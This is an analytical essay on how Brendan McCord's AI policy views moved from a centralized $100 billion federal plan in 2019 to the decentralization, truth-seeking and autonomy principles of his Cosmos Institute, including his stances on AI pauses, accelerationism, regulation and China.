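The earlier interviews give little sign that he told the story differently. The topics listed for Infinite Loops' *Brendan McCord — AI and the Philosophy of Technology* (2024) begin with the institute's origins and include open source and China, but not his time in government. In the American Optimist episode of December 2024, Lonsdale spent about four minutes on a segment called "Submarines to Building AI Companies" before turning to the need for philosopher-builders. McCord's Pentagon years came between the submarines and the AI companies, so he may well have discussed them there. The Going Big! Podcast description of May 2025 does include defense, tracing his path from the ocean to "the front lines of defense innovation" and finally to philosophy. But that is the show's summary, and it doesn't explain how one stage led to the next.

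In a Cosmos Institute post in April 2026, McCord answered a reader who had asked whether the institute's philosophical depth would put off people who were not already interested. He replied that he had "sold two companies and wrote a national AI strategy" and still could not fill that single sheet of paper. He wrote that many capable builders had never had anyone give them the right books or help them through the hard parts, and that "Cosmos partly exists because I was one of them."

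The strategy was the Defense Department's, so "national" is too broad, but McCord's point doesn't depend on the word. He cited the strategy, like the companies, to show how far a person can get without working out what they believe. He did not say that this had made the strategy worse, or that anything he saw at the Pentagon had led him to philosophy.

In 2019, McCord described a different turning point in his career, a speech by Ash Carter. He told Eye on AI that he came to the speech with an engineering degree, business training and experience on submarines, and that these had led him to work on AI for national security. He had not yet sold the companies or, by his later account, discovered philosophy.

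## How do the institute's ideas compare with the AI policy McCord argued for in 2019?

In August 2019, McCord wanted the federal government to spend up to $100 billion on AI over five years. He told Eye on AI that the military and intelligence agencies were making good progress. He saw the country's biggest gaps in economic competitiveness and the future of democracy, by which he meant individual freedoms and fair, accountable and transparent AI systems. By 2024 he was warning that attempts to govern AI from the top could themselves erode freedom.

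### The $100 billion plan

McCord gave a rough total of "tens of billions, or a hundred billion dollars". For comparison, he cited the Manhattan Project, which he said cost about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. When the host, Craig Smith, asked where the money would go, McCord gave examples.

| Proposal | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Stipends of $25,000, to triple the number of US citizens in computer science graduate programs | $1 billion |
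| A tax deduction for companies that train workers in AI | Nearly $1 billion |
| An "American cloud credit" worth $10,000 of computing per student | $1 billion |
| Research on quantum and brain-inspired computing | Well over $1 billion |
| A larger earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages | About $1.5 billion |
| Government purchases of ethical and safe AI | $400 million to $500 million |
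| A network of universities to collect and share data | $300 million |
| Shared test sites for robots, drones and self-driving cars | About $100 million |

These add up to a little over $6 billion a year, about a third of what $100 billion over five years would allow, so the $100 billion was an estimate of scale rather than a budget.

McCord took the idea of government purchases from clean energy. If agencies bought fair lending software, accountable facial recognition and interpretable criminal justice AI, companies would have a reason to make them. The wage credit was a hedge, because nobody knew whether AI's gains would go mainly to "those at the top who own the robots". The government could raise or lower the credit as the answer became clearer.

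Earlier in the interview, Smith had asked whether the country needed a new department for AI. McCord preferred a middle course, in which agencies such as DARPA kept their own projects and a new "American AI Institute" brought together officials, academics, businesses and philanthropists to do research and advise the government. He made his most centralizing proposal when Smith asked a leading question about whether a central authority should also coordinate the spending. McCord agreed, saying that one structure should manage the money for coherence, that an existing agency should add hundreds or even thousands of staff to do it, and that other agencies should carry out the work.

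He also wanted the United States to compete with China's exports of surveillance technology. A few days earlier, the press had reported that Huawei staff had helped the Ugandan government spy on its opponents, and McCord called such exports "a seizure of power". He proposed AI that protects privacy instead, including federated learning, which trains a shared model while each hospital or phone keeps its own data. He thought the West could give the technology away, as Google did with Android, and that if it was good enough, systems without off switches or ethical safeguards would become less useful by comparison.

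### The three pillars

McCord announced the institute's principles in its 2024 launch post. They are reason, decentralization and human autonomy, and he connects each with a philosopher.

The institute's idea of reason comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that people need access to many opinions to find the truth. McCord thinks AI could help by letting many more minds work on a problem together. He fears an "autocomplete for life", in which people accept easy answers and stop inquiring, which would harm science and public debate as well as individual thinking.

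McCord draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who studied American democracy in the 1830s, for his ideas about decentralization. Tocqueville thought a free society depended on the associations its citizens formed for themselves. AI could make it easier to start and run such groups. But McCord believes that current AI systems, and the ways people govern them, tend to concentrate power. He also worries that people will withdraw into private worlds that AI has tailored to them.

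Human autonomy requires both freedom from outside control and the ability to think and choose well, which takes practice. McCord credits Aristotle with identifying the traits this ability requires: self-mastery, deliberation and courage. Convenience threatens these traits from within. The outside threat he names is top-down governance, which he says has grown out of fears about AI safety, a wish to centralize power, or "pushes for a particular vision of fairness".

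By 2026 the institute was calling the first pillar truth-seeking. When a reader asked McCord why anyone should prefer his values to China's, he argued in a reply published by the Cosmos Institute that a moral system has a legitimate claim on people only if they can genuinely endorse it. Endorsing it requires the ability to reflect and judge, so he concluded that every moral system depends on autonomy, even one that ranks individual judgment below total welfare. He admitted that some Islamic theology is a hard case, because it holds that an act is good because God commands it. He answered that choosing to submit differs from submitting without ever having had the choice. A believer could accept that difference and still deny that the choosing is what matters.

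R. J. Snell had made a more basic objection in *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI*, published in The New Atlantis in the fall of 2024. McCord had described reason as an umpire between competing views. Snell replied that an umpire has to know what the game is for, and that McCord had no full account of the human good. Snell suggested turning to the Aristotelian tradition. McCord uses Aristotle, but mostly to describe the traits a person needs in order to choose, and much less to decide what to choose. In 2026 McCord said the institute was defending the conditions in which people can build different kinds of lives, and was not offering a final doctrine. That leaves much of Snell's objection unanswered, because a builder who accepts all three pillars still has to decide which lives are worth helping people to lead.

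### Against pausing and against accelerationism

In the launch post, McCord's main argument against pausing AI is that an open society could not enforce a pause and would be unwise to try. He asks readers to imagine a pause before Darwin or Einstein. The comparison is loose, since someone can want to stop companies from building a particular machine without wanting to stop scientists from thinking.

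He had made a fuller case early in 2024, in the Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*. "Existential pessimism" is his name for three overlapping movements that worry about human extinction: rationalism, longtermism and effective altruism. He thinks they let a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweigh everything else, which could justify drastic measures such as a world government. He also thinks their focus on extinction distracts them from nearer harms, including isolation, propaganda and the loss of white-collar jobs. In *AI*, a paper for the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship, McCord describes the camp's proposals as ranging from pauses to bombing data centers, with centralized governance across borders as its main demand. He argues for resisting such control.

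A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay complained that it misrepresented AI safety, since many of the field's founders were optimists and even utopians. McCord's own description of rationalists who hope that technology will free people from suffering and death supports the complaint. "Pessimism" may describe their view of badly controlled AI, but not their hopes for the technology.

McCord is closer to the accelerationists. He shares their gratitude for markets and science and their belief that the future is open. He disagrees with them when they treat growth as the purpose of human life or would accept machines as humanity's successors. He points out that classical liberals such as Locke and Montesquieu relied on individual rights and limited government to guide progress, and did not expect it to guide itself.

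### Regulation, China and safety in 2026

Another reader asked McCord in 2026 about a left-right coalition for "sensible regulation" of AI. He liked the coalition but thought regulation was the wrong focus for it. He compared the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, to an illness caused by a doctor. He thought it had created costs that only the largest companies could bear and had done almost nothing about the risks. He gave no evidence for either claim. He would rather people asked what to build, fund and teach, and which institutions to form.

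McCord conceded that China's AI strategy was coherent and philosophically serious. But he thought it was brittle, because a government that suppresses inquiry can't find out when it is wrong, though he called this "a bet, not a proof". He opposed a single global regime for AI because it would violate decentralization. He wanted different political communities to be able to develop AI in their own ways "without crushing each other in the process". He recognized that this is difficult because some governments' way of developing AI includes controlling their citizens.

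McCord does not assume that AI more capable than people would be safe. He would trust such a system only as far as people could correct it, challenge it and refuse its guidance, and only within institutions that preserve human judgment. He did not explain who would make an unwilling company build its systems this way, which is a gap in the position of someone so skeptical of regulation.

### What carried over

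McCord's opposition to authoritarian uses of AI has hardly changed. In 2019 he objected to Huawei's part in Ugandan surveillance. In a later Spectator article, *How can we develop AI that helps, rather than harms, people?*, he cites Soviet bureaucracy and Chinese surveillance as warnings. But he now also sees threats from Western regulators, concentrated power in AI, and people's own taste for convenience, in addition to foreign governments.

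McCord has also been concerned with individual freedom throughout, but he has come to mean more by it. In 2019 he talked about privacy, human rights and the rule of law, which protect people from others. The institute is at least as worried about people who have all these protections but let a chatbot make their decisions for them.

A less obvious continuity is the requirement that people be able to stop or correct an AI system. The off switches of 2019 serve much the same purpose as the correctable systems of 2026. In 2019, however, McCord had a plan for spreading them through standards, government purchases and a free Western alternative.

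The institute's grants may owe something to the Pentagon's method of starting small, but this is a fairly weak inference, since McCord credits the model to Tyler Cowen. He told his and Green's audience that the institute had backed 100 projects in a year with grants of $2,000 to $10,000. The Pentagon's small teams were supposed to keep expanding their work, whereas the grants pay for many unrelated prototypes, most of which never need to grow. McCord has also become critical of founders who simply release a product and keep adjusting it.

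There is better evidence for his interest in institutions that combine different kinds of talent. In 2019 he said the United States had done well in the early Cold War because it fused talent from government, business and universities, and that it needed a new way to do so. McCord says he modeled the institute partly on the wartime MIT Radiation Laboratory. He does not connect either of them with what he said in 2019, though the resemblance is close. His proposed American AI Institute would have brought government officials, academics, businesses and philanthropists together in a flexible organization that did its own research. The Cosmos Institute does something similar without the government officials, whereas the Radiation Laboratory ran on federal money.

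### From a federal program to private institutions

The largest change is in who should direct the work. In 2019 McCord wanted one federal structure to set priorities for up to $100 billion. In the 2024 essay he was skeptical of order designed from above and favored "decentralized, evolutionary, and adaptive reform". In 2026 his example of how to renew a society was Benjamin Franklin's subscription library, a private institution.

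The contrast is sharpest on fairness. In 2019, McCord argued that the government should spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year to create a market for AI that met its idea of what was fair and ethical. Five years later, he listed pushes for a particular vision of fairness among the threats to autonomy. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can buy software it considers fair without forbidding the sale of other kinds. But he had become much more suspicious of officials who decide what fairness means.

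McCord's reasons for favoring decentralization changed too. The Pentagon strategy had put decentralized projects on a common foundation because that was a faster and cheaper way to spread AI. He now values decentralization mainly because it limits the damage when powerful people are wrong. He wrote that it lets people "try things, get them wrong, and leave".

The 2019 interview contains some early signs of the later view. McCord wanted a market-based system for distributing computing power, and he complained that much of the defense budget subsidized the past. On climate change, he hoped that determined people outside government would make progress where politics had failed and then draw the government in.

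The record between 2020 and 2023 is too thin to date the change closely. CNAS lists *The West Is Testing Out a Lot of Shiny New Military Tech* as McCord's, but it is a Vox report by Guyer (2022) that quotes him and identifies him as a hedge-fund manager. McCord called the war in Ukraine the first broadband war because Starlink's satellite internet let Ukrainian forces send high-quality video, while earlier armies had only low-bandwidth links. He thought Ukraine was about half a generation ahead in fitting new technology to new ways of fighting. He is not quoted on central planning or autonomy, so the report shows only that he was still commenting on defense in September 2022, after he had begun to read philosophy.

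The Mill Fellowship, which McCord created with the Mercatus Center before he founded the institute, is a better clue. It was meant to give entrepreneurs time to study basic questions, so he was already using a private program, named after a classical liberal, to influence technologists. In March 2024 the topics listed for his Infinite Loops interview included "The Man of the System Dilemma". The phrase recalls Adam Smith's "man of system", who imagines he can arrange people like pieces on a chessboard. McCord therefore distrusted central direction by early 2024, and this distrust probably developed during the two or three years of reading before that.

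### A change of mind, or a different question?

McCord does not mention the $100 billion plan in any of these later pieces, so it is unclear whether he would still support it. He may have been answering a different question, since Smith asked him how the United States could compete with China and what that would cost, while the institute asks what AI does to the people who use it. Bi's *the one thing you must never outsource* presents McCord's view that handing our decisions to AI is the danger nobody discusses. McCord has also said that he designed the pillars for individuals and institutions, and that applying them to states would take "real philosophical work".

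The 2019 plan supports this reading more than its size suggests. It contained very little regulation, and most of the money was for students, computing, data, research and wages. In 2026 McCord still wanted people to concentrate on what to build, fund and teach. Opposing the EU AI Act is consistent with favoring federal stipends for computer scientists.

But both sets of views address who should steer the technology, and McCord's answers differ. In 2019 he wanted the United States and other "techno democracies" to extend their model and shape global standards. In 2026 he put more weight on letting different societies find their own way. In between, he read Hayek's case against central planners, which applies directly to an agency with $100 billion to allocate. McCord has described Hayek's importance to him but has not said that Hayek changed his mind about federal spending, so that link is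 an inference.

McCord most likely did change his mind, but mainly about central direction. He had not turned against government altogether. In the 2024 essay where he warned of a world-state, he also wrote that technological progress opens up great possibilities when it is "paired with good government".
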